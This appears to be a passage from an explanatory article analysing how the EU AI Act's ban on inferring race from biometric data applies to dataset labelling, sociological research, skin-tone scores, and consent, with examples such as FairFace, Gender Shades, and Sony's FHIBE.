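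The shop probably could not avoid the ban by saving its pictures and calling the sorting "labelling a dataset". The European Commission treats a social media platform as breaking the ban if it infers users' political views from their uploaded photos and then sends them targeted messages, though the platform may well hold those photos lawfully. The exception therefore cannot cover every label on a stored picture, and it presumably does not cover labels used to decide how to treat the people pictured.

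The effect of customers' consent is more disputed. The GDPR allows companies to process sensitive data with explicit consent, and the AI Act's general provisions leave the GDPR intact, so the Future of Privacy Forum sees an unresolved conflict between the two laws. The European Commission says the ban further restricts what data protection law would otherwise allow. The Commission's view seems more convincing, because consent under the GDPR lifts the GDPR's own prohibition but not necessarily one in another law.

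The labelling exception fits best when a developer uses race labels to check a dataset's balance, provided that the developer acquired the pictures lawfully. Article 4a may also give the developer a legal basis for processing the labels. But the developer could not rely on it to publish a dataset with race labels, as the FairFace team did, because the developer must keep the labels secret and delete them. The labels may also be wrong. If FairFace mislabels half of the Latino faces, a dataset that looks balanced from its labels may not be.

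**A sociologist who counts groups in news photographs** is probably acting legally, but this is less certain. The photographs are images in a dataset, and labelling them doesn't affect how anyone treats the people pictured. This fits the wording of the labelling exception, although the Commission's examples do not include it. Whether a collection of downloaded news pictures is "lawfully acquired" depends on copyright and data protection law.

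The research exclusion gives some sociologists a second defence. It should cover a classifier that a university team trains and uses only for its own study, as Ash and colleagues did for the *New York Times* and Fox News. It does not cover a commercial vision-language model, because the company developed it for general use. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers FairFace, which academics built and published as research but businesses can also use. A sociologist in the EU would therefore take less legal risk with a purpose-built classifier than with GPT-5 mini, even if GPT-5 mini were more accurate.

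The GDPR's requirements still apply under both exceptions. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Court of Justice ruling that processing which reveals sensitive information counts as processing sensitive data. Labelling an identifiable politician's race would therefore need its own legal basis, such as the GDPR's provision for scientific research.

### Does a skin-tone score infer race?

The European Commission states that a system that sorts people by skin or eye colour would not be prohibited, unlike one that deduces race. A program that only records an L* value or a PERLA colour should therefore be legal. But the Commission also lists skin colour among the physical features that systems use to assign people to categories, including sensitive ones such as race.

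Whether the ban covers a skin-tone score probably depends on what the score is used for. If a researcher labels everyone with an L* below 50 as non-White, the program is inferring race. In the Brazilian study, the average skin-tone scores of self-declared White and non-White candidates were only 0.62 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow bell curves and the two groups are equally large, even the best cut-off would put only a little over 60% of people in the right group, compared with 50% by guessing. Poor accuracy would not make the labelling legal, as with the voice example.

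The ban is harder to apply to a study that never assigns a race but uses skin tone as a stand-in for it, for example by reporting a skin-tone wage gap as evidence of racial discrimination. The Future of Privacy Forum asks how the ban will apply to systems that do not explicitly infer a sensitive trait but enable similar outcomes, and the Commission does not answer this. A study of discrimination by skin colour itself has a stronger case for falling outside the ban, because skin tone is what the researcher wants to measure.

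### The consent dispute

A study can comply with the law and still use pictures of people who never agreed to take part. In 2019 NBC News reported that IBM had used about a million Flickr photographs in Diversity in Faces, a dataset meant to make face recognition fairer, without the knowledge of many of the photographers and people pictured. The photographers had licensed the pictures for reuse, but those licences did not include consent from the people in them. The pictures came from YFCC-100M, the collection that also supplied most of FairFace's photographs.

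Critics also object to guessing a person's race from a photograph even when that person has given permission to use it. Someone may be happy to appear in a newspaper but not want a stranger's program to label their race, especially with a category they reject.

Defenders answer that nobody can measure discrimination without knowing which groups people belong to. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a well-known example, tested three commercial programs that recognise gender. The researchers took photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from government websites and labelled their skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale. They needed these labels to find that the programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

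Asking for permission can also distort a count. Suppose 20% of the people in a newspaper's photographs are Black, and 30% of them agree to take part, compared with 50% of everyone else. Black people would then make up 13% of the sample. Requiring individual consent could therefore make studies of who appears in the news inaccurate as well as harder to carry out. This argument does not justify using the same pictures to train a classifier, because developers can recruit volunteers for that.

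As a compromise, Lee and Velez deleted the photographs in their study of US officials once FairFace had classified them. This prevents anyone from stealing the photographs or reusing them for face recognition. But the officials still have no say, and their predicted race remains in the data. Other researchers also can't check the labels against the same pictures or run a better classifier on them.

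In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, published in *Nature*, Xiang and colleagues (2025) introduced FHIBE, Sony AI's set of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The participants were paid and gave informed consent, which they can withdraw. They reported their own ancestry, age and pronouns, so nobody had to guess these from their faces. Developers can use the photographs to test whether a program works equally well for different groups.

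FHIBE shows that a benchmark for testing software does not need pictures taken without permission. It is much less useful for checking race labels in social science, because it records ancestry instead of race and has only about 24 people per country or area on average. To test a classifier of ascribed race, researchers would also have to ask human raters what race the participants appear to be. Nor could researchers use error rates from FHIBE to correct a count of faces in the news, because people who volunteer to be photographed for a dataset may differ from the people newspapers show.
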